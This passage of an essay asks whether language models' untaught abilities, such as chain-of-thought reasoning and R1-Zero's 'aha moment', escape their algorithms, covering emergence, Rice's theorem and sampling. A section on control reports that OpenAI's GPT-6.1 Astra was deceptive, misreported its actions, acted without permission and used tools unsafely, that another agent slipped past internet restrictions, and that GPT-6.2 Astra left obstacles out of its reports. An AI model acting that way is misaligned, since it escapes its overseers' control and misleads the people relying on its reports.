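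The same idea works with numbers. Suppose some training texts connect heavy rain (A) with waterlogged football pitches (B), and others connect waterlogged pitches with postponed matches (C), but no text mentions both rain and postponements. Heavy rain waterlogs the pitch 90 per cent of the time. Referees postpone 80 per cent of matches on waterlogged pitches and 10 per cent of matches on other pitches. If rain affects matches only through the pitch, then

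P(C | A) = P(C | B) × P(B | A) + P(C | not B) × P(not B | A) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

A model that answers at once has never seen A and C together. In the experiments, such models answered with how often C happens overall. If heavy rain falls before 30 per cent of matches, and 10 per cent of pitches are waterlogged without it, C happens about 34 per cent of the time. A model that first writes down the state of the pitch can use two relations it has learned well, and its estimates average about 73 per cent over many attempts.

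Prystawski and colleagues proved that, for a simple chain of variables, estimating the intermediate ones first gives a less biased estimate than answering directly. They then trained small transformers on ten artificial worlds, each with 100 two-valued variables linked at random. Certain pairs of strongly related variables never appeared together in training. When each training sample came from a neighbourhood of linked variables, the models estimated the relationships in these pairs much better if they first generated values for other variables. When each sample showed nearly all the variables, doing so made almost no difference. When the samples grouped variables that had little influence on one another, the models had no reliable relationships to chain together. Irrelevant intermediate variables did not help either, so the gain did not come just from producing more text.

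Nobody specified which variables the models should go through. With well-grouped samples, 70 per cent of the models' chains included variables that accounted for all of the known variable's influence on the target, compared with 34 per cent with badly grouped samples. For pairs of variables that had appeared together in training, the models answered almost perfectly without steps.

These worlds are far simpler than a GSM8K problem, and Prystawski and colleagues say that their findings apply less well to prompts with worked examples. But the experiment shows that ordinary next-token training can produce useful intermediate steps when the data has the right structure. The code had no reasoning routine, and the training samples were lists of variables and values rather than demonstrations of reasoning.

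### Getting steps without showing any

If pre-training supplies the steps, a model should be able to produce them without examples in the prompt. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, tested this by adding "Let's think step by step" after each question. Once the model had written its reasoning, they added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to get a final answer. They mainly used a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Its score on GSM8K rose from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent. On MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems, they also compared other phrases:

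| Text added after the question | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.7 |
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| First, | 77.3 |
| Let's think | 57.5 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5 |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |

The word "First," is a natural way to begin a written solution, and it worked almost as well as the full instruction. It contains no arithmetic, so the method for solving the problems must already have been in the weights, and the added text made the model more likely to use it. With eight worked examples the score rose to 93 per cent, so examples can contribute something that a cue does not. On one set of commonsense questions, however, the score fell from 68.8 to 64.6 per cent with step-by-step prompting.

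OpenAI had not published the details of its training data, so its instruction training might have included step-by-step answers. But Kojima and colleagues also found large gains in the original GPT-3 and in PaLM, so such answers are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) gave models a bare question, without even a request to reason step by step. They changed only the code that picks the first token of the answer. They tried each of the ten most probable first tokens, rather than only the top one, and then used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. One question asked for the price of 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60 per cent of the price. The largest PaLM-2 model usually gave the wrong answer, $60. Starting from the tenth most probable token, the same model worked out the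 full price, subtracted the discount and reached the correct answer, $64.

Wang and Zhou needed a way to choose among the ten answers without knowing the right one. For each token of the final answer, they took the difference between the probabilities of the model's top two candidates. In the glasses problem, the average difference was 0.994 for the answer with steps and below 0.06 for the others they list. They combined the differences where several paths gave the same answer, then picked the answer with the largest result. This raised the model's score on GSM8K from 34.8 to 63.2 per cent. The version of the model trained to follow instructions scored 67.8 per cent. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, went from 9.9 to 25.1 per cent.

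People designed the rule for picking answers, but it contains no mathematics. On complex artificial tasks, chains of thought were rarer among the alternatives, and worked examples seemed to teach the model a method rather than bring out one it already had. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026) extends the technique to questions with free-form answers and reports further gains even for models already trained to reason.

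### Rewarding right answers

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training procedure makes the high-scoring ones more probable. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, is the best-documented case. DeepSeek started from its V3-Base model and used no worked solutions during reinforcement learning.

At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program compared each final result with the known solution, or ran tests if the answer was code. It also checked that the reasoning was inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. The reward weighted correctness and format equally, and did not depend on which reasoning steps the model took.

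The training method, called GRPO, compares each answer with the others for the same question. If answer i has reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Leaving the format aside, if 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. The procedure makes tokens in the right answers more probable and tokens in the wrong answers less probable. A useful step and a pointless remark in the same answer get the same credit. But over thousands of questions, useful steps appear in right answers more often than pointless remarks do, so their probability increases more.

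If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same reward, so training cannot favour one over another. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that reinforcement learning cannot improve a base model that never reaches a right answer, even by luck.

On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. It reached 86.7 per cent when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. Accuracy on the hardest problems in the MATH collection rose from about 55 to 90 per cent. The answers also became much longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length.

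R1-Zero still had some guidance, because each question was preceded by an instruction to think through the reasoning before answering. People or institutions had also written the training questions and answers, though *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study, describes the source of this data as unknown. DeepSeek first trained R1, the better-known model, on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human-like style, so the claim that reasoning developed through reinforcement learning alone applies to R1-Zero but not to R1.

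### The "aha moment"

Partway through training, R1-Zero was solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and began to recheck its work. DeepSeek presented this as a sign that the model had developed new strategies by itself. DeepSeek also counted ten words associated with reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found that the count rose to five to seven times its starting level. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply after step 8,000.

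Answer length explains some of this, because the list included "but" and "however", and longer answers have room for more of every word. At step 8,200 DeepSeek also doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and *DeepSeek-R1* attributes a jump in length and performance at that point to the change. The rise in "wait" came at about the same time, so the higher limit may have contributed to it.

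Liu and colleagues then gave 500 MATH questions to V3-Base, the model DeepSeek had used to train R1-Zero. Before any reinforcement learning, V3-Base already wrote phrases such as "Aha! I can use this" and "Wait, I'm overthinking". R1-Zero wrote such phrases more often, but reflection did not necessarily make its answers more accurate. Reinforcement learning had therefore increased an existing behaviour, which V3-Base probably learned from text in which people, or other language models, correct themselves.

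The words are also an unreliable guide to the behaviour. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites a replication in which the model corrected itself in complex ways without saying so. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) therefore used GPT-4o to look for four kinds of behaviour rather than keywords alone: abandoning an earlier method, checking a result, splitting a problem into parts and working through all the cases.

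Even the lengthening of answers may be partly a side effect of the training formula. GRPO divides the adjustment for each answer by the answer's length, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets. This favours long wrong answers over short ones. When Liu and colleagues removed the division, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer, and the model did as well as before. To that extent, the lengthening came from code that people wrote without foreseeing this effect.

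A model's score before training can also mislead. The base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged about zero across five mathematics tests when given the instructions DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, but 38 per cent when given only the questions. Reinforcement learning that starts with those instructions could appear to create an ability when it is largely restoring one that the instructions had suppressed.

### Does the training create abilities or select them?

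A more demanding test is whether the trained model can solve problems that its base model cannot. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave both kinds of model many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts.

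An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen. The base model solves the first problem 30 per cent of the time and the second 2 per cent of the time. Training raises the first figure to 90 per cent and lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the base model averages 16 per cent and the trained model 45 per cent. If a model has probability p of success at each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. After 200 attempts at each problem, the base model has almost certainly solved the first and has a 98 per cent chance of having solved the second, while the trained model can solve only the first. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they examined makes existing solutions more probable and narrows the range of problems a model can solve, but they found that distillation can add new reasoning patterns.

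One objection is that a model given many attempts can guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses have a 63 per cent chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues read some of the successful solutions and found valid reasoning, which partly answers the objection.

A more basic difficulty is what it means for a solution to be "already in" the base model. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a base model gives some probability to every possible text, including every correct proof of a given length. With unlimited attempts, it would eventually produce every such proof. The result is informative only because a few hundred attempts were enough. Whether training creates a solution or selects it therefore depends on how improbable the solution must be to count as missing from the base model, and there is no natural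 threshold.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) sorted the sentences in reasoning models' chains of thought into types, according to the models' internal activity. For each type they found a steering vector, a list of numbers that, when added to a base model's internal activity, makes the model more likely to write that type of sentence. The base model then worked on mathematics problems while the researchers added these vectors at points chosen with the help of the reasoning model, without changing the base model's weights. In the best case, steering only 12 per cent of the tokens closed 91 per cent of the performance gap between the base model and the reasoning model.

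This is good evidence that base models can already carry out most of the individual steps. It doesn't show that they can reason equally well without help, because the timing of those steps came from the trained model, and choosing when to check a result or try another approach is a large part of solving a hard problem. The tests also used GSM8K and a set of 500 MATH problems, many of which base models can solve on their own.

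Other experiments have found abilities that the base model did not show. Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) trained a small model for longer and on more varied tasks than usual, and it then solved some problems on which the starting model failed however many attempts the researchers allowed. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, ran a cleaner test using invented operations on strings of letters. Their model first learned the operations one at a time. Reinforcement learning on problems that combined two operations then enabled it to handle combinations of more than two, which it had not seen in training. Ordinary next-token training on the same data did not have this effect.

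These findings are compatible with those of Yue and Venhoff if reinforcement learning can combine the base model's skills in new ways, but often doesn't need to when the base model already solves some of the training problems. On this reading, reinforcement learning does more than select from what the base model can already do, but it still depends on pre-training for the underlying skills and on the base model reaching a right answer often enough to earn a reward.

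### What people supplied and what training found

"Not explicitly programmed" is therefore true of the step-by-step method, but misleading about the training, because people wrote the objectives and most of the data. The objective in pre-training was to predict text, and nobody had word problems particularly in mind. For R1-Zero, it was to get mathematics and programming questions right, so the improvement on such questions was exactly what DeepSeek had set out to achieve. The data included many solutions with their steps laid out, though few were written to train a machine. No person wrote the weights that turn a new question into a suitable series of steps, but this does not support the idea that the ability came from nowhere.

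R1-Zero's mixing of Chinese and English in the same chain of thought came about in much the same way, without anyone asking for it. DeepSeek suspects that it came from the training text, which was mostly in those two languages, and the original reward did not penalize it. The company later added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this kept the language consistent throughout training but slightly lowered scores on programming problems.

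## Does behaviour that nobody programmed escape the program?

Nobody at DeepSeek asked R1-Zero to mix Chinese with English, and nobody wrote the steps PaLM uses to solve word problems. The second premise of the three-step argument, which is older than electronic computers, is that a program's algorithm does not govern what nobody programmed. The argument uses this premise to get from such facts to a claim about how the machine works.

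In the 1840s the English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished, could not originate anything: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." Read strictly, this means that a machine following orders can do only what its makers know how to order. People who think language models go beyond algorithms share this assumption. They argue that because the models do things nobody knew how to order, they must be more than machines following orders. If the assumption is wrong, it supports neither their conclusion nor Lovelace's.

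In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace's remark did not rule out a machine that learns. He then considered a sharper version of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines frequently surprised him, mostly because he worked out what to expect in a hurry and got it wrong. He thought the objection wrongly assumed that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. Someone who has learned the rules of chess, for example, doesn't yet know the best reply to every opening.

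Turing also gave an example that did not involve haste. He set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that took a sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its response to an untried number. Yet Turing wrote every step of the program himself, and anyone with a copy could have found the answers by running it.

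A critic could say that these cases only involve people who were careless or hadn't seen the code. A better test is a program whose code is fully visible and short enough to memorise.

### An ant with two rules

The American computer scientist Christopher Langton described such a program in 1986. An imaginary ant stands on an endless grid of white squares, facing north. At every step it follows one of two rules:

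- On a white square, turn right, paint the square black and move forward one square.
- On a black square, turn left, paint the square white and move forward one square.

The first six steps look like this, with each square given by its distance east and north of the start.

| Step | Ant stands on | Colour it finds | Turn | Ant moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | white | right, to face east | (1, 0) |
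| 2 | (1, 0) | white | right, to face south | (1, −1) |
| 3 | (1, −1) | white | right, to face west | (0, −1) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | white | right, to face north | (0, 0) |
| 5 | (0, 0) | black | left, to face west | (−1, 0) |
| 6 | (−1, 0) | white | right, to face north | (−1, 1) |

The ant goes round a block of four squares, comes back to the one it painted black at the start, and turns left for the first time.

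For a few hundred steps the pattern stays small and is often symmetrical. Then it grows into an irregular patch, and the ant wanders in it for thousands of steps with no visible order. After about 10,000 steps the ant starts repeating a sequence of 104 steps for ever. Each repetition moves it two squares sideways and two squares up or down, so it builds a straight diagonal road away from the patch, although neither rule specifies a diagonal road or a 104-step cycle.

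The road still comes from the rules. The ant reads a colour, turns, paints and moves at step 10,500, just as it did at step 5. Anyone who starts again with a white grid gets the same blot and the same road. Changing a rule can remove the road. If the ant also turned right on black squares, it would circle the same four squares for ever.

Once the road has begun, the ant's path is easy to predict. After another 1,040,000 steps, it will have repeated the sequence 10,000 times and moved 20,000 squares horizontally and 20,000 vertically. It is much harder to predict from the two rules alone that a road will form, or when it will begin. People found the road by running the program, and they have seen it form from many other starting patterns.

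But some facts about the ant follow from the rules without running them. Mathematicians have proved, for example, that it never stays within a limited area. If it did, some arrangement of colours, position and direction would come up twice, because a limited area allows only a finite number of them. Each arrangement has only one possible predecessor, so the ant would have to follow one closed loop for ever. At the rightmost square in the loop's highest row, it could only enter from the left and leave downwards, or enter from below and leave to the left. The ant turns at every step, so its moves alternate between horizontal and vertical, and it always enters a given square in the same one of those two ways. It would therefore make the same turn on every visit to this square. But each visit changes the square's colour, which reverses the next turn. This is a contradiction, so the ant must eventually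 leave any limited area.

### Weak and strong emergence

In 1997, the philosopher Mark Bedau used the term "weak emergence" for patterns like the road, which people can derive from the rules, but only by simulating the system step by step. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* quotes Bedau's remark that this is "a purely formal notion" about which derivations exist. This answers the critic who attributes all surprises to carelessness, because in Bedau's view even the perfect calculator imagined by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace would have to simulate such a system to find out what it does.

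It is hard to be certain that a pattern meets this definition, because failing to find a shortcut for predicting the ant's road does not prove that none exists. The same system can have some properties that people can discover only by running it and others that they can prove in a paragraph, so "emergent" applies to particular facts about a system rather than to all of its behaviour.

The definition of weak emergence does not support the second premise. A behaviour is weakly emergent only if the rules, followed step by step, produce it, so weak emergence cannot be evidence that a behaviour escapes the program.

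*Emergence* (2025), a review that covers several sciences, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who defines a phenomenon as strongly emergent if the facts about it are "not deducible even in principle" from the facts about the level below. According to *What is emergence, after all?* (2025), strong emergence might, for example, involve layers of nature with their own fundamental rules, which might even break the laws of physics. The paper adds that working scientists who use the word "emergence" almost always mean the weak kind.

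*Emergence* reports that the physicists George Ellis and Barbara Drossel have both defended strong emergence, arguing that condensed matter, which includes solids and liquids, provides real cases. It also gives its author's impression that most physicists favour the weak view. If Ellis and Drossel are right, their argument may apply to computer chips, which are solid, but it would then apply equally to a chip running a spreadsheet. Because the argument concerns how solids relate to their particles, it would give no reason to treat a language model's answers as less algorithmic than a spreadsheet's.

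The ant also differs from a language model in where its structure comes from. Krakauer and colleagues use "knowledge-out" for emergence from simple parts, as in a crystal, and "knowledge-in" for emergence in systems that take in structure from their surroundings, as language models do in training. The ant is a knowledge-out case because it starts with two rules and a blank grid. Training may well have stored a method for subtraction in a language model's weights, whereas no part of the ant's rules stores the road. The ant is therefore harder to explain for anyone who thinks that a program governs only what somebody put into it.

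Krakauer and colleagues also object to studies that call an ability emergent simply because nobody explicitly trained the model for it. They think familiar ideas such as learning and compression describe most such cases well enough.

### Looking for strong emergence in a log

Only strong emergence would support the second premise, and it would require that nobody could deduce a language model's behaviour from its starting point, even in principle. That behaviour is the text the model writes, and the weights, the input and any random draws determine every token of it. Anyone with a full record of these can therefore deduce the whole text, however long it takes.

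A believer in strong emergence would need to find a place where the deduction fails. The search could go as follows:

1. Record the weights, the input, the random draws and the result of every operation while the model answers a question.
2. Repeat the calculation on a second machine, with the same rounding and the operations in the same order.
3. Find the first result that differs.
4. Check for faulty hardware, and see whether the difference comes back on other machines.

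A faulty memory chip would also make a replayed calculation differ from the original, but the differences would be unrelated to the subject of the text. If differences appeared on machines with no faults whenever the model was working on a proof, and never when it was writing a recipe, that would be startling evidence that something besides the arithmetic was affecting the result. A high score on a mathematics test is not evidence of this, because the replayed calculation would get the same score.

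A strongly emergent property might leave every number in the computation unchanged, but then the text would be unchanged too, and anyone could deduce it from the program. Such a property would not support the claim that the model's behaviour escapes the program. Chalmers thought consciousness was the one clear case of strong emergence, and he did not claim that it makes any calculation come out differently. Whatever remains to be explained, such as what it is like to be the system, is not something the model does.

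### Havlík's case for emergent abilities

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Vladimír Havlík makes the fullest case that a neural network differs in kind from an ordinary program. He starts from what he calls "creation without understanding". Engineers build networks deliberately and know exactly what each artificial neuron does: it gives some inputs more weight than others, adds them up, and passes on a result. Yet they cannot explain how or why a finished network can do what it does.

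Havlík reserves the word "algorithm" for traditional symbolic programming, in which a person writes logical rules in order, and he takes the Turing machine as its model. A person can follow such a program rule by rule as it runs and check the value of each variable. A network that recognises cats is different because its ability is spread across the weights and does not sit in any one neuron or layer. Nobody can predict from a list of rules whether it will recognise the next picture.

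Havlík draws this contrast because people can trace the steps of a Turing machine but cannot interpret a trained neural network. He thinks the indeterminism of neural networks is only apparent, and that a trained network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input, as a Turing machine does.

He then argues that abilities and neurons are "symmetrically irreducible", meaning that there is no analytical way to derive the abilities of the whole network from the activity of each neuron, or the reverse. He sees the same gap between the training data and what a network learns from it. As part of his evidence, he cites a finding that changing one weight by about 0.0000000001 at the start of training can affect the outcome as much as replacing all the initial weights with new random ones. He compares this with the weather, which is unpredictable in practice although the equations that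 describe it are deterministic. Drawing on Bedau, he also argues that researchers can find out which abilities a network will acquire only by training it.

Havlík applies this to chain-of-thought prompting as well. Some researchers credit a model's success to examples or instructions in the prompt rather than to the model. He replies that the neurons receive all input as numbers, with nothing to mark some as instructions and others as the question, so the ability belongs to the whole system, inputs included. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the prompt as outside help. It also fits the ordinary view of a program, in which the result depends on both the code and the input.

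Much of his account is convincing, in particular his refusal to define emergence by the shape of a graph, but the contrast with algorithms is its weak point. He describes the execution of a symbolic algorithm as fully predictable, but Langton's ant follows two symbolic rules that anyone can trace, and people still have to run it to find the road. Being able to follow each step therefore doesn't mean being able to foresee the result. Engineers can also trace every multiplication in a forward pass, but they usually can't tell what a given multiplication contributes to recognising a cat, which is a problem of interpretation.

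Turing answered a closely related argument about people. No set of rules tells a person what to do in every situation, such as when a traffic light shows red and green together, and some took this as evidence that people cannot be machines. Turing separated rules of conduct, which a person can know and follow, from laws of behaviour, which describe what a body does whether or not anyone knows them. A person without a complete set of rules of conduct could still be governed by laws of behaviour. Havlík's cat network may have no rules of conduct about cats, but its weights and arithmetic are its laws of behaviour, and engineers have a complete copy of them, which nobody has for a human being.

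Havlík sometimes seems to go further than weak emergence, as when he writes that there is no satisfactory way, even in principle, to deduce a network's generalisation from a detailed description of what each neuron does. He may well be right if he means that such a description would be unintelligible without ideas like "cat" and "generalisation". But if he means that the outputs do not follow from the description, this conflicts with his own statement that a network with fixed weights is deterministic. A complete description of the neurons includes the last layer, which gives the output. He reports no calculation whose result differed from what the weights and the input required.

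His argument mainly supports one of the five senses of "non-algorithmic", that nobody could have predicted the behaviour without running the system. He also accepts that no person wrote the rules. He suggests that no compact method exists, because what a network has learned generally can't be translated into logical rules. But he bases this on the size of networks and the difficulty of reading them, which explains why researchers haven't found such a method without showing that none exists. He rejects the idea that the input leaves the output open once the weights are fixed and sampling is set aside, and he doesn't argue that the behaviour is uncomputable.

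### Does history matter more than rules?

Marín (2025) borrows from theoretical biology in *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models*. A system is ergodic, roughly, if the average over one long run equals the average over many separate runs. Marín argues that language models are not ergodic, because early words affect everything that comes later. The opening of a story, for instance, limits what can happen to its characters. He treats the models as complex adaptive systems, which he says have no single equation or rule that controls them.

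An algorithm can be non-ergodic, so this does not show that the models are not algorithms. For example, a program of a few lines can toss one virtual coin and then print either "heads" for ever or "tails" for ever. It is not ergodic, because the share of heads in any single run is 0 or 100 per cent, while the average over many runs is 50 per cent.

The remark about having no single rule also doesn't fit a language model very well. The same forward pass, with the same weights, produces the probabilities for every token. History affects the result only through the text in the model's context. If a person pastes in the opening of a story, the model gives the next token the same probabilities as if it had written that opening itself. Marín's account may help explain why long answers are hard to foresee, but it doesn't support the claim that they escape the program.

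### Why there is no general method for predicting programs

The main mathematical results about unpredictability come from the study of algorithms. The best known, which goes back to Turing's work in 1936, is that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop.

To see why, suppose that someone had written a perfect checker. A programmer could then use it to build a contrary program. This program takes the text of a program and uses the checker to test whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If the result is yes, the contrary program runs for ever, and if the result is no, it stops. When the contrary program is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker is wrong about this program, so no perfect checker can exist.

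In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a much broader result, now called Rice's theorem. It covers any property that concerns what a program outputs for given inputs, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property. One example is answering 9 to the cafeteria problem. If an algorithm could always determine whether a program does this, it could also be used to find out whether any program P stops on an input x. One would write a new program that ignores the question about apples, runs P on x, discards the result and then prints 9. The new program answers 9 only if P stops, so the algorithm would reveal whether P stops, which no algorithm can do for every P.

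Every program is an ordinary algorithm, even though the task of judging all programs correctly is uncomputable. Both proofs treat programs as text that other programs can read, run and build on. The limits hold because these systems are programs, and because programs can carry out such a wide range of procedures. It is therefore a mistake to conclude, as people sometimes do, that programs must be doing something beyond computation because nobody can predict them in general.

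Rice's theorem also leaves room for many successful predictions. It rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about a particular program, as they did with the ant. The theorem does not directly apply to a language model with fixed weights and a limit on text length, because such a model has a finite number of possible inputs and somebody could in principle try them all. In practice there are too many to try, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^4,699 different texts of 1,000 tokens. The theorem becomes relevant when a model can write and run any program with no fixed limit on time or memory. In either case, developers have to rely largely on testing a sample of what the system might do.

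### Out of the makers' control

Developers who can test only a sample of a system's behaviour may miss behaviour that they would have wanted to prevent. This is the sense in which a system can escape its makers' control, and it can happen even when the computer does exactly what the program specifies. Conversely, people can control a system whose program does not determine its results. A lottery machine that takes its numbers from a Geiger counter is an example, because its owners get exactly the behaviour they want and can switch it off whenever they like.

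OpenAI found that it had limited control over GPT-6.1 Astra. It dropped the model's planned October 2026 release because of internal test results, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* of September 2026. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

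Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports a trade-off described by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Developers want a model to stay within the limits of its task without giving up as soon as it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less "lazy" in this sense but worse at respecting limits. One plausible explanation is that the training that made the model more persistent also made it more willing to push past restrictions, though the published accounts do not establish this.

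Training can produce a tendency to exceed the user's permission without anyone at OpenAI writing an instruction to do so, and the computer then follows the trained weights exactly. According to the reports, OpenAI could detect the unwanted behaviour and withhold the model, but could not remove the behaviour reliably enough in time for the planned release. None of the reports describes a calculation that departed from the model's code, weights and inputs.

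In their usual remedies, developers also assume that behaviour depends on the program and its surroundings. They can train the model further, which changes its weights, or restrict what its output can trigger. Restrictions can fail even when they work exactly as written. Mint also reports that another OpenAI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and asked a public chatbot questions.

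OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after that incident. It resumed only after cutting off their internet access, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports, and in November it released a new version, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's safety document for the model, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's previous release, in most tests of whether it follows human intentions. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work.

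## Is a running language model an algorithm, and does retraining change that?

People usually expect an algorithm to give the same answer to the same question and to stay the same until somebody rewrites it. Language models seem to do neither, since a chatbot often answers a repeated question differently and companies keep replacing their models with retrained ones, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra. Some researchers have taken the varying answers as a sign that the models are more than ordinary programs, and others have used the retraining to argue that models generate knowledge non-algorithmically.

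### The loop that writes an answer

Once training is over, the code that produces an answer is short. Without the parts that only make it faster, it looks like this:

```
text = tokens of the prompt
generator = start_generator(seed)
repeat:
    scores = forward_pass(weights, text)
    if temperature == 0:
        token = the token with the highest score
    else:
        probabilities = softmax(scores / temperature)
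        token = draw(probabilities, generator)
    append token to text
until token is the end marker or text is too long
```

The temperature is a number that controls how strongly the loop favours high scores. The code divides each score z_i by the temperature T before it applies softmax, so token i has the probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The probabilities are about 87, 12 and 2 per cent at a temperature of 0.5, and 51, 31 and 19 per cent at a temperature of 2. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the code skips it and picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

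The generator produces numbers that look random but follow a rule. A very small one could multiply its last number by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after division by 16. Starting from a seed of 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11 and so on. The sequence repeats after 16 numbers, though generators in real use run for far longer before repeating. Dividing by 16 turns the first four numbers into 0.375, 0.0625, 0.5 and 0.6875. If a number below 0.67 selects the first token, one from 0.67 to 0.91 the second, and anything higher the third, the loop picks the first token three times and then the second token once. It will make the same choices whenever it starts from 7 with these ranges.

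A clerk could in principle carry out the whole loop by hand, including the random draws, just as they could a single forward pass. The length limit ensures that the loop ends.

One can still ask whether the generator is part of the model. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2026) criticises a method for working out what a model would have written in reply to a different prompt. The method assumes that engineers can change how the sampling works without changing the model, and Beckers thinks this does not take language models literally. If the model includes its generator, the prompt and the seed determine the answer. Otherwise, the model determines only the probabilities, which it still calculates by exact instructions.

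### Does real randomness help?

A developer could replace the pseudorandom number generator with a Geiger counter, making the token sampling truly random. One might hope that such a system could answer questions no ordinary program can.

Mathematicians have known since the 1950s that random choices don't let a machine compute any function that an ordinary algorithm can't. Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic (2012), in *From the Closed Classical Algorithmic Universe to an Open World*, list probabilistic Turing machines among the many models that turned out to compute no more functions than the simplest Turing machine. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin as it works and answers each yes-or-no question correctly more than half of the time. An ordinary program can find the same answers without chance, though much more slowly, by imitating the machine on every possible series of tosses. There are eight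 possible series of three tosses, and if five of them lead to "yes", then "yes" has a probability of at least 5/8 and must be the right answer. If three tosses don't settle the matter, the program tries all series of four, then five, and so on until one answer passes the halfway mark.

The proof requires the coin's probability of heads to be a number that a program can calculate, as it is for a fair coin. If the digits of that probability encoded which programs eventually stop, a machine could estimate them by tossing the coin often enough, and so answer questions that no program can answer in general, but only because the coin's bias already contained the answers.

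Randomness does produce something uncomputable in another sense. In *Definability in the Real Universe*, a paper on logic and physics, Cooper (2011) notes that random sequences, as mathematicians define them, are always uncomputable. If a Geiger counter's clicks were truly random, a program that copied them forever would print a sequence that no program could print by itself. But a second run would print a different sequence, and neither would be the answer to any question. A language model that drew its tokens this way might write a text that nobody could reproduce, but it would not gain the ability to solve a new kind of problem.

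### Why answers vary at temperature zero

At temperature 0 the loop never uses the random number generator, so the same prompt should always get the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) calls the cause "not stochastic, but numerical", and that numerical cause is rounding.

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The effect is easier to see with three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

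*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, includes a more extreme case. Horace He and his colleagues took eight numbers that add up to exactly zero, summed them in thousands of random orders, and got 102 different results.

The usual forward pass of a language model contains no operations whose results depend on which calculation finishes first, although some other operations do. Many engineers had blamed graphics chips for changes in the order of addition between two runs of the same program. These chips do thousands of calculations at once, and the sums would vary at random if the chips added up results in whatever order the calculations finished. When He and his colleagues multiplied the same two tables of numbers on such a chip 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last bit.

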